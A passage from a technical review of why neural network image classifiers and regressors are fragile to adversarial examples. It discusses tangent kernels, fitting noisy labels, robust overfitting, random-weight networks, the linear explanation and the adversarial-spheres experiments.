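Networks in ordinary use train with larger steps, and their kernels change. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) tracks this change in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Loo and colleagues recomputed the kernel from the current weights after each epoch, or pass through the data. With ordinary training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and came close to its final form within about 30 epochs. Adversarial training produced a different kernel about as quickly.

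Attacks built on the initial kernel did not transfer at all to the fully trained networks. Tsilivis and Kempe found the opposite for lazy two-layer networks. The results most likely differ because ResNet-18's features changed so much. Loo and colleagues conclude that theories based on the initial kernel may not accurately describe adversarial examples in practical networks.

They then asked how robust a classifier could be if it used a network's features without the function the network had already learned. They first trained the network as usual. In a second stage, they froze its features, subtracted its existing output and trained a new linear combination of the features for 100 epochs. They call this centred training. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without an attack and then under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255.

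| Source of the frozen features | Ordinary second stage | Adversarial second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 34.1% / 0.0% | 10.5% / 6.3% |
| 100 epochs of ordinary training | 85.1% / 41.4% | 84.9% / 76.2% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7% / 55.5% | 81.2% / 57.5% |

ResNet-18 classified only a third of the test images correctly with its initial features, although a longer second stage might have raised this. A model with so many errors hasn't overfitted benignly. Adversarial examples are puzzling because they fool networks that are otherwise accurate, and on this network and dataset the initial kernel isn't that accurate.

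The second row is harder to interpret. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy, yet a new classifier built on its features had 41%, without training on any attacked images. Loo and colleagues suggest that every stage of training contributes to the network's final output, and that most of the output comes from early, fragile kernels. By epoch 30 the network has essentially fitted its data, so the more robust late kernel adds little. If this explanation is right, the network's fragility depends on when in training it fitted its labels, as well as on its final features.

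The robust accuracies in the table may be too high. Loo and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps, and they warn that its effectiveness against centred models is unproven. Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The 76% figure is also far above the 52% that ordinary adversarial training achieved in the same experiments. The 41% figure varied between runs, with a reported spread of almost 10 points. A stronger attack designed for centred models would show how much of this robustness is real.

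The gain also depends on keeping the features frozen. After 10 epochs of adversarial training, centred training with frozen features reached a robust accuracy of 62%. When Loo and colleagues let the features change in this second stage, robust accuracy fell to about 45%, even with a step size so small that the kernel barely changed. Either small changes to the features reduce robustness, or freezing them makes the attack less effective.

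Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the kernels of convolutional networks, and their results broadly agree with Loo and colleagues'. During adversarial training, the kernel changed more than in ordinary training and settled sooner. It also gave more weight to its strongest patterns, which tend to be the robust ones in fixed kernels. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) objects that earlier studies examined the kernel only early in adversarial training, although it can keep changing later. The length of the lazy phase may therefore depend on the training method.

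### Sensitivity with unlimited data

Label noise can't influence a model with unlimited data, because the errors average out. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, use this setting to separate the effects of architecture and training from those of noise. Their inputs are random vectors in d dimensions, and the true function is xᵀBx plus a constant, where B is a fixed matrix. They measure a model's sensitivity by the average squared norm of its gradient with respect to the input, divided by the same quantity for the true function.

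They first consider a network whose m neurons square their inputs and which trains fully, so that it learns its own features. In the limit of large m and d, it finds the best approximation to B that m neurons can represent. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of B in decreasing order, then

sensitivity = (λ₁² + … + λ_m²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

test error = 1 − sensitivity

where the test error is a share of the error made by always predicting zero. If the eigenvalues are all equal and the network has half as many neurons as the input has dimensions, both quantities are 0.5. Adding neurons lowers the error and raises the sensitivity by the same amount.

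Dohmatob and Bietti present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that persists without noise. The trade-off is mild because the fully trained network is never more sensitive than the true function, so feature learning without noise causes no excess fragility in this setting.

A lazily trained network can be fragile because of its random initialization. Its output still includes the starting function f(x; w₀), which can be very sensitive to the inputs. Dohmatob and Bietti show that the trained network keeps this sensitivity if the random weights are badly scaled. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the starting function when they compared networks with the kernel, so that function can't account for the fragility they found.

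Loo and colleagues' results suggest that a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples can also come from a function it has already learned. When they froze the features of an ordinarily trained network but kept its existing output, the classifier had little or no robust accuracy. Robust accuracy reached 41% only after they subtracted that output.

### Fitting noise in learned features

Neither Tsilivis and Kempe nor Loo and colleagues added wrong labels to their training data, so their experiments test whether kernels predict fragility but leave open whether fitting noise causes it in a network that learns features. The kernel formula gives one reason to think it might. Lazy training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. Random label errors are spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, most of which have small eigenvalues, so training fits most of the noise late. If an ordinary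 network also memorizes its wrong labels late, its kernel may have almost stopped changing by then. The network would then fit the noise much as a linear model does, using features it has already learned.

However, the linear calculation can't simply be repeated for those features. It relies on label errors being random relative to the features, so that their effects on a new input mostly cancel. A network that learned its features from the same labels may have adapted them to some of the errors. The extra squared length nσ²/S would also depend on how much faint variance the learned features contain and how strongly small pixel changes affect them.

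Loo and colleagues' two-stage design could test whether the linear mechanism also operates in learned features. A researcher could learn features from one half of a dataset, freeze them, and fit the other half twice, once with correct labels and once with some of them flipped. The label errors would then be independent of the features, as the linear argument requires. If the flipped labels barely changed ordinary accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy, the mechanism would be operating in learned features too.

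## Is every model that fits noisy labels fragile?

A model that fits a wrong training label exactly gives a wrong answer at that training input. An attacker who can move a correctly classified input onto that training input will therefore succeed. This argument makes no assumption about weights or kernels, so it covers deep networks as well as linear models. But it applies only to inputs that have a mislabeled training example within the perturbation budget.

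### Wrong labels in every neighbourhood

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, turned this argument into a theorem about any classifier that fits noisy labels exactly and still becomes optimal on ordinary inputs as the training set grows. They assume that inputs can fall anywhere in a bounded region and that every input has some chance, however small, of being mislabeled. They prove that, with enough training data, every point in the region is close to one where the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier.

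The proof covers the region with a finite number of small balls. With enough training examples, each ball almost certainly contains at least one with a wrong label. The classifier reproduces that label, so every point in the ball is close to an error. The balls can be arbitrarily small if the training set is large enough, but the theorem doesn't give the required size.

These errors can occur throughout the input space and still be very rare. Each mislabeled training point has a small region around it where the classifier is wrong, and the total probability of these regions shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Belkin and colleagues point out that this fits what experimenters see in neural networks, where random noise seldom causes an error but a directed search nearly always finds one.

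The size of the basin around a mislabelled example depends on how the model interpolates. A simplex is the counterpart of a triangle in higher dimensions. If a ten-dimensional simplex has a training example at each corner and one of them is mislabelled, a nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on about a tenth of the simplex, while a classifier that blends the corner labels linearly is wrong on only about a thousandth. No interpolating method can eliminate the basin entirely, because it must still give the wrong label at the mislabelled example itself.

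Sanyal and colleagues proved a version with an explicit sample size. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data. Each ball holds inputs of only one class, and a random input falls into any given ball with probability at least c₂/N. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ N/(η c₂) × ln(N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ under a budget of 2ρ.

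The proof starts with a single ball. A random training example lands in it and has a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/N. The chance that none of the m examples does both is at most exp(−mηc₂/N), which the condition on m makes no larger than δ/N. By a union bound over the N balls, the chance that at least one ball has no mislabelled example is at most δ. If every ball has one, an attacker can move any new input in a ball onto a mislabelled example of the same class by shifting it at most 2ρ, because two points in the same ball are never further apart than that.

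If the data form 1,000 equally likely clusters and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 1.15 million training examples are enough to make every input in the clusters vulnerable with 99% probability. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 115,000 are enough. This holds even for a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training inputs. If new inputs never coincide exactly with training inputs, that classifier has zero error on unmodified new inputs, but an attacker can still fool it on every input in the clusters.

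### The price of fitting noise in regression

Peng and Yang calculate what interpolation costs a model that predicts a number. They consider every model whose prediction comes within δ of each training label, and find the lowest adversarial risk that any such model can guarantee for all true functions of a given smoothness β. The inputs spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, leaving no part of it empty. If r is the perturbation budget, this best guaranteed risk is, up to constant factors,

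r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + average over x of E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

The maximum runs over the training points within distance r of x. ξᵢ is the random error in the i-th label, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

The first term arises because the true function changes within the attacker's reach, and the second comes from the ordinary difficulty of learning from n examples. Both apply to every model. Interpolation adds the third term, because the attacker can pick the training point within reach that has the largest label error.

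Fitting noisy labels imposes a minimum level of fragility on every architecture, but a model need not be more fragile than that. Peng and Yang reach this minimum by taking a good non-interpolating model and changing its predictions only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points.

How much interpolation costs depends on how closely the model fits:

| Degree of interpolation | Tolerance δ | Effect on the best guaranteed risk |
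|---|---|---|
| Low | At least a constant times √(log n) | No extra cost |
| Moderate | Between a constant and (log n)^t, with t < 1/2 | Once r reaches about n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n |
| High | At most a constant times the standard deviation of the noise | The extra cost is about nr^d while that is small; once nr^d reaches about 1, the risk no longer tends to zero |

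A model in the low regime hardly has to interpolate. The largest of n normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so a model with a tolerance of that order can leave almost all the noise unfitted.

In the high regime, nr^d is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. Once it exceeds a multiple of log n, the adversarial risk grows in proportion to log(nr^d), because the largest of many random errors grows with their number. The interpolator's guarantee is then worse than that of a model that always predicts zero.

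More data can therefore make an interpolating model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". They demonstrated it in simulations with one input variable, from −2 to 2. In one test case, with 80 training examples and no attack, a standard smoothing method had a risk of 0.072, and a similar method that fits every label had a risk of 0.093. When an attack could shift the input by up to 0.05, the risks rose to 0.158 and 0.827.

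In another test case, with an attack budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the smoothing method's risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating method's risk from 1.233 to 2.246. An attacker starting from a typical input could reach about 4 training points in the smaller set and 15 in the larger one.

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterized networks are "fundamentally incapable of achieving robustness" against such attacks. Their proof supports this when the number of dimensions d is fixed and the number of training examples n grows until the attack budget exceeds about n^(−1/d). Whether the result applies to image classifiers depends on how large that threshold is for them.

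### How close are wrong labels to new images?

The table gives n^(−1/d) for 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and compares it with the usual image budget of 8/255.

| Dimensions | Critical radius | Multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 19 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.996 | 32 |

In two dimensions, the usual budget of 8/255 is well above the critical radius, so an attacker can reach many training points. In 3,072 dimensions, the critical radius is nearly the whole range of a pixel value. The theory ignores constant factors, and a more careful count could halve this radius, but it would still be about 16 times the budget. If images filled the cube evenly, the expected number of training images within 8/255 of a typical new image would be about 10^−3,689, and interpolation would add practically no error in Peng and Yang's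 formula.

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so real photographs may lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than the cube. The intrinsic dimension of that set should then replace d, but 50,000 images would be dense enough for the noise-fitting explanation at a budget of 8/255 only if that dimension were no more than three or four. With 20 dimensions, it would take about 10^30 images. Peng and Yang's theorem also assumes that the data fill the cube, so it would need a new proof for such a set.

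A calculation from dimension alone would miss any tight clusters in a real dataset, so it is better to measure the distances directly. Yang and colleagues did this for both training and test images. Every CIFAR-10 test image was at least 0.220 in ℓ∞ distance, or seven times the usual budget, from every training image with a different label. They used the labels as recorded, so a correctly labelled test image of a cat is at least that far from every mislabelled training image of a cat.

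The other datasets gave similar results. The smallest distance between a test image and a differently labelled training image was 0.812 for MNIST, compared with the usual attack budget of 0.1. It was 0.110 for house numbers, with a budget of 0.031, and 0.224 for a subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 0.005. On these test sets, an attacker with these budgets can't move a correctly labelled image onto a mislabelled training image of its class. The theorems hold for every architecture, but the mechanism behind them can't explain the adversarial examples that researchers find on these benchmarks.

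That leaves only long-range effects like those in the linear model. Sanyal and colleagues themselves say that classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than memorizing noisy examples alone would make them.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect of label noise using only two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They then attacked the network with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 64/255, or about 0.25.

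When the pixel noise was weak, all the examples of a digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't memorize the wrong labels. Its test error and adversarial error both stayed low. When the pixel noise was stronger, the network used it to tell the examples apart and fitted every label. With a pixel noise variance of 1, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise levels while the adversarial error rose sharply.

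Sanyal and colleagues regard this as confirmation of their theorem, but the distances suggest another mechanism. With a noise variance of 1, two noisy copies of the same digit will almost certainly differ by much more than 0.25 in at least one of their 784 pixels, so the attacker couldn't have moved a test image onto a mislabelled training image. The wrong labels must have affected the network's predictions well beyond the distance that the theorem covers.

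The network's internal representations support this reading. When Sanyal and colleagues plotted the activations just before the last layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. A small change in the pixels had moved the image far in the network's representation. Early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, adversarial examples were much less common. This comparison is a small-scale version of the test that stops training before a network memorizes its noise, and the result favours the noise-fitting explanation for this task.

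They also trained a convolutional network on all of MNIST with various shares of random labels. Its adversarial error rose sharply as the share increased, and its standard error rose much more slowly. This shows that fitting random labels can make a network less robust, but MNIST's own labels contain far fewer errors than the noisiest of these training sets.

Adversarial training prevents some of this memorization. With random labels on 15% of the MNIST training set, ordinary training fitted every label, whereas an adversarially trained network missed 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomized 15%. About 8,100 of the 9,000 randomized images would have received a wrong label, since one random label in ten is right by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven out of eight wrong labels.

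Adversarial training also does not reliably distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct example, such as an unusual kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified but ordinary networks fitted. These tended to be images that a network classifies correctly only if it has seen them in training. Failing to memorize them also causes errors on similar test images. When the ℓ2 budget in adversarial training rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell from 95.25% to 81.62%.

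Some models avoid the harm because they can't fit the noise. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a problem in which the inputs lie in short intervals on a line, and a hidden rule about the binary digits of the nearest whole number determines the class. A model restricted to such rules can't fit the wrong labels, so it averages them out and ends up accurate and robust. A model that can label any collection of intervals can fit every training label and still predict ordinary inputs perfectly, but if it fits them all, its adversarial error is at least 0.1, however small the allowed perturbation. In a separate experiment, training on more detailed class labels also made a network more robust.

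Peng and Yang trained a network on real data with few dimensions. It predicted the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median standard risk over 100 random splits of the data rose from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial risk for a budget of 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Standard risk was lowest at epoch 30, and adversarial risk was lowest at epoch 20.

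The theory should apply to this kind of problem, because an attacker could reach about 12 training examples from a typical input if the cars were spread evenly over the square. When the network used all the available predictors, the adversarial risk grew less relative to the standard risk, which Peng and Yang attribute to the higher dimension. But the improvement may have come from the extra predictors explaining some of the variation that the two-input network had to treat as noise. Peng and Yang also had no noise-free version of the data for comparison, so they couldn't separate the effect of fitting noise from other effects of long training.

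### Robust overfitting

Training for longer can also make adversarially trained networks less robust, even when nobody has added wrong labels. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point, further adversarial training kept improving results on perturbed training images but worsened results on perturbed test images. The paper called this robust overfitting. The table shows it for ℓ∞ attacks.

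| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the error was lowest shortly after the first reduction in the training step size, at epoch 100. Neither smoother reductions nor a different network size prevented the later rise. Stopping at the best point worked as well as more elaborate methods. It lowered the error of basic adversarial training to 43.2%, compared with a published 43.4% for TRADES, which balances ordinary and robust accuracy. Of the other remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabelled data sometimes improved on early stopping.

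Robust overfitting resembles the harm that the noise-fitting explanation predicts, but the CIFAR-10 labels are mostly correct. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes that adversarial training creates its own noise. A strong perturbation can change how likely an image is to belong to each class, but training keeps the original label, and the mismatch acts like a wrong label. Replacing those labels with corrected versions of a model's predicted probabilities reduced robust overfitting. This supports the explanation, although softer labels might also help for other reasons.

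*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that when the training set contained wrong labels, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted them. But robust test accuracy also declined late in training with the original labels, so robust overfitting doesn't require added label errors.

Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is severe on CIFAR-10 for large ℓ∞ budgets and much weaker at 2/255. We would expect this if larger perturbations make the original labels less appropriate. But the paper looks for the cause in the features that networks learn for different classes, so the dependence on budget doesn't establish that the labels are responsible.

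*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives a different explanation from earlier work. It tracked test images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The final network still classified these images correctly when they were not attacked. The paper suggests that memorizing noise had left the useful features intact but moved the decision boundary closer to the images.

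*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the network minimizes. The paper reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, though elsewhere it says only that the overfitting is milder. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations based on training dynamics, the stability of the algorithm and the complexity of the functions a network must represent.

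Even if robust overfitting comes from fitting noise, it accounts for only part of the fragility in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, robust error was 43.2% at its lowest, and overfitting raised it by 8.2 percentage points.

### Networks that fit wrong labels and stay robust

Networks can also fit wrong labels without becoming fragile. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, prove this for two-layer networks on the kind of data that Chen, Cao and Gu used for linear classifiers: two scattered clusters in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with a small share β of wrong labels. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget α reaches zero robust training error, so the network reproduces every label, right or wrong, even when the attacker perturbs the training inputs. On new data, its robust error is at most

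β + 2·exp( −cλ‖μ‖² × ( (‖μ‖/C)·√(n/d) − α/‖μ‖ )² )

provided the difference in the inner brackets is positive. Here c and C are constants, and λ describes the shape of the scatter. When the second term is small, the robust error is close to β, as in the linear case.

Wang and colleagues also question the earlier proof for linear classifiers because it doesn't show that the trained classifier has a small robust error on its training data.

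A simplified calculation shows how a model can fit wrong labels without becoming fragile. Wang and colleagues prove that training is nearly linear in their setting, so the calculation uses a linear classifier. Its weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. There are 100 training examples in 50,000 dimensions, and 10 of them are mislabelled. The cluster centre has length 15, the scatter around it has variance 1 in each dimension, and the attacker can shift an input by up to 1.5.

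For a new input from the positive cluster, the 90 correct labels outweigh the 10 wrong ones and give an average score of about +18,000. Random scatter changes the score by about 2,500, and an attacker can shift it by about 3,800, so neither is likely to change its sign.

A mislabelled training input from the same cluster gets the same +18,000, but the sum also includes its overlap with itself. That overlap is about 50,000 and is subtracted because the label is wrong. The total is about −32,000, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label, and the attacker can't change that either. New inputs barely overlap with the scatter of any training example, so the memorized labels hardly affect them.

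This doesn't contradict the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, because new inputs here are far from the mislabelled ones. Two inputs from the same cluster are typically about 316 apart, more than 200 times the budget, so 100 training examples are far too few to put a wrong label within the budget of every new input.

Belkin and colleagues' theorem keeps the number of dimensions fixed while the training set grows, until there are mislabeled examples throughout the space. Wang and colleagues require the number of dimensions to grow faster than the training set, exceeding about n² log n for n training examples, so the examples stay far apart. Peng and Yang fix the number of dimensions, as Belkin and colleagues do, but their results concern regression, where any large shift in the prediction counts as an error, even one that wouldn't change the sign of a classifier's score.

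The high dimension also prevents the long-range harm that occurs in linear regression, because fitting each wrong label requires only a small change to the weights, as in Chen, Cao and Gu's result.

Wang and colleagues also ran experiments with 100 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled, and between 500 and 1,500 dimensions, which is fewer than their theorem requires. The networks fitted all the perturbed training data, and their robust test error approached 10%. This error was higher when the attack was stronger, the clusters were closer together or there were more dimensions. The proof requires attacks that are small compared with the separation between the clusters. Wang and colleagues say their result is compatible with robust overfitting because of this limit and their special data distribution.

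CIFAR-10 satisfies neither set of conditions. With 50,000 training images, the theorem of Wang and colleagues would require more than 2.5 billion dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072. Its images are also much too far apart for the covering argument to apply at the usual perturbation size. Neither result therefore settles whether a network that memorizes wrong CIFAR-10 labels must be fragile. The answer depends on how far each memorized label affects the network's other predictions.

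## Are networks fragile when they do not interpolate?

A network that has memorized no wrong labels can still be fragile. Even an untrained network with random weights can be fragile, and interpolation can't be the reason, because the network has fitted no labels.

### Networks with random weights

Even a random linear function f(x) = w·x shows the effect. The shortest perturbation of an input x that changes the output's sign has length |w·x|/‖w‖. When the input dimension d is large, a random w is usually almost perpendicular to x, so this length is typically only about ‖x‖/√d.

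A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values all equal 0.5 has length 27.7, and a random boundary typically lies about 0.5 away from it. An attacker can cross that boundary by raising or lowering every value by about 3/255, which is less than half the usual budget.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that random ReLU networks are also fragile when each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x of dimension d, a perturbation of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output. An attacker can find it by following the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest.

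Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, then showed that one gradient step is enough in two-layer networks wider than their input. If the inputs have length √d and the neurons are smooth functions, three things hold with high probability, again up to logarithmic factors:

|f(x)| is about 1

‖∇f(x)‖ is about 1

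‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ is at most about ‖δ‖/√d

The third line means that the gradient hardly changes while the input moves a few units, so the network is almost linear over that distance. A step of constant length, only about 1/√d of the input's length, is then enough to flip the output's sign if it pushes the output in the opposite direction. ReLU networks need a separate proof because their gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. For these networks, Bubeck and colleagues add that the attacker could use a direction that depends only on the weights, so the same perturbation works on many inputs.

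*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) later extended the result to deeper networks. In every row of the table, the perturbation has length of order ‖x‖/√d, apart from logarithmic factors in the first row.

| Result | Random network | Main conditions |
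|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, constant depth | Each layer much narrower than the last |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth | Width far below exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat above d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, constant depth | No layer extremely narrow compared with the widest |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, constant depth | Smooth neurons (not ReLU); width can't grow much between layers |

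For convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) gives a weaker result. It holds for networks of any width, but the perturbations are larger and the paper gives no method for finding them.

All these theorems assume a fixed depth, and some restriction on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of d can compute an almost constant function, so no small change to the input flips the sign. Their main theorem is also asymptotic, and with the constants in their proof, even a network with one hidden layer would need more than 10^700 neurons for the theorem to apply. But in experiments, Bubeck and colleagues found small perturbations that flip the sign in deeper random networks of ordinary size.

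### Does training remove this weakness?

Vardi and colleagues object that trained networks are not random, so what holds before training may not hold afterwards. The theorems also show only that a random network's output is sensitive. An adversarial example in the full sense requires a model that was correct to begin with, and a random network has not learned the task.

In the linear case, a random function's output is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, whereas weights aligned with the input would give ‖w‖‖x‖. Training turns the weights towards the differences between the classes, which increases the inputs' distance from the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, this distance could in principle grow by a factor of up to 55. How much it grows in real networks is an empirical question, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

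Networks that train lazily, with weights that stay close to their random starting values, remain fragile. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that such networks can predict new data well and still be fooled by a one-step gradient attack. This fits Dohmatob and Bietti's finding that a lazy network can keep the sensitivity it had at its random starting weights. The proof is weaker evidence about networks that learn their own features.

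In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham used ordinary training to teach networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They rescaled every MNIST image to length 28 and then attacked 1,000 images. A perturbation a few units long was enough to change the classification of most of them. The random-weight theory predicts a distance of about 1 to the decision boundary, so training had moved the images further from it, but not by much compared with their length. These networks may have fitted all their training labels, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of their fragility.

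### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy apply similar arithmetic to trained models in their linear argument. Changing each of n input values by ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the shift is about 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 5.9 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528.

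Whether 5.9 is a large shift depends on the score the model gives without an attack. If the weights and the input values have unrelated signs, most of their products cancel, and the ordinary score grows only in proportion to √n. The attacker's advantage then grows as √n, which is the same factor as in the random networks. But if every extra pixel adds evidence for the right class, the score also grows in proportion to n, and extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a linear model fragile. (*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which offers a rival explanation, describes the linear one as generally accepted at the time.)

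Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model, a linear classifier they had trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The model has 785 parameters, one weight per pixel and a constant, which is far too few to memorize random labels for its roughly 12,000 training images. Its error rate was 1.6% without an attack and 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.25. Because the model is linear, they could compute the worst perturbation exactly.

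This is good evidence that networks can be fragile without being overparameterized. The allowed perturbation is large, about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that deep networks share this weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. As evidence, they report that their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear, also fools deep networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. They also report that radial basis function networks, which are much less linear, were less vulnerable.

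*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces that meet at creases. The paper reports many creases between an image and its adversarial version, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie on the same piece.

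That result rules out the literal version, but a weaker version may still be true. Counting creases shows how often the slope changes, not by how much. In the theorems on random ReLU networks, a small perturbation may cross many creases, yet the network's gradient barely changes because each neuron contributes so little. To settle this for trained networks, researchers would have to measure how far the gradient turns between an image and its adversarial version.

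### Unlimited data without noise

*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, trained a network on points from two concentric spheres, without label noise. The network had two hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, though it is unclear from the description whether that is the total or the number per layer. It never saw the same point twice, so it couldn't memorize a point through repetition. Because there were no wrong labels to fit, it fit its data only in the sense that its answers were almost always right.

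The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, so they are only 0.3 apart, and no classifier could withstand every ℓ2 perturbation longer than 0.15 on both. Gilmer and colleagues therefore searched for errors only along a point's own sphere, where the right answer can't change. The average distance to an error was 0.18, which is more than half the gap between the spheres, whereas for photographs the distance to an error is small compared with the gap between classes. The result is still surprising because random testing had found no errors.

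With the same training procedure, errors were closer in higher dimensions. The attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem about spheres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator you choose. Suppose a model's errors form a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else on average. Even a cap that covers 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator, where most points are. If μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the average distance from a random point on the unit sphere to the nearest error is at most about

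Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and still only 0.23 for one error in ten million. The formula holds for every model, whatever the source of its errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, using training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For the networks whose error rate they could measure, the distances were close to the limit.

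On this dataset, then, the fragility follows from an error rate that is tiny but not zero. To see why any errors remain, Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler network whose neurons square their inputs. After a rotation of the input into coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀, it assigns a point to the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. Suppose instead that half of them are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so that all are outside this range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is close to 0.8 and the network classifies the point correctly. Fewer than one random point in a trillion would be misclassified. But an attacker can raise the sum to 1 by moving a typical point about 0.26 along the sphere, towards the coordinates with α = 1.2.

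When trained on an unlimited supply of points, the squaring network got all 500 coefficients right and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). Limited data can therefore cause fragility even when every label is correct. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* likewise suggests that the networks overfit locally even without noise.

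The training objective also contributed. When Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network with perfect coefficients, further training lowered its average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and it barely rises when the network makes errors in places that random points almost never reach.

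*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that fragility on the spheres is avoidable, since a method based on distances between training points would yield a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest sample. The method works because two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84.

### Do photographs behave like spheres?

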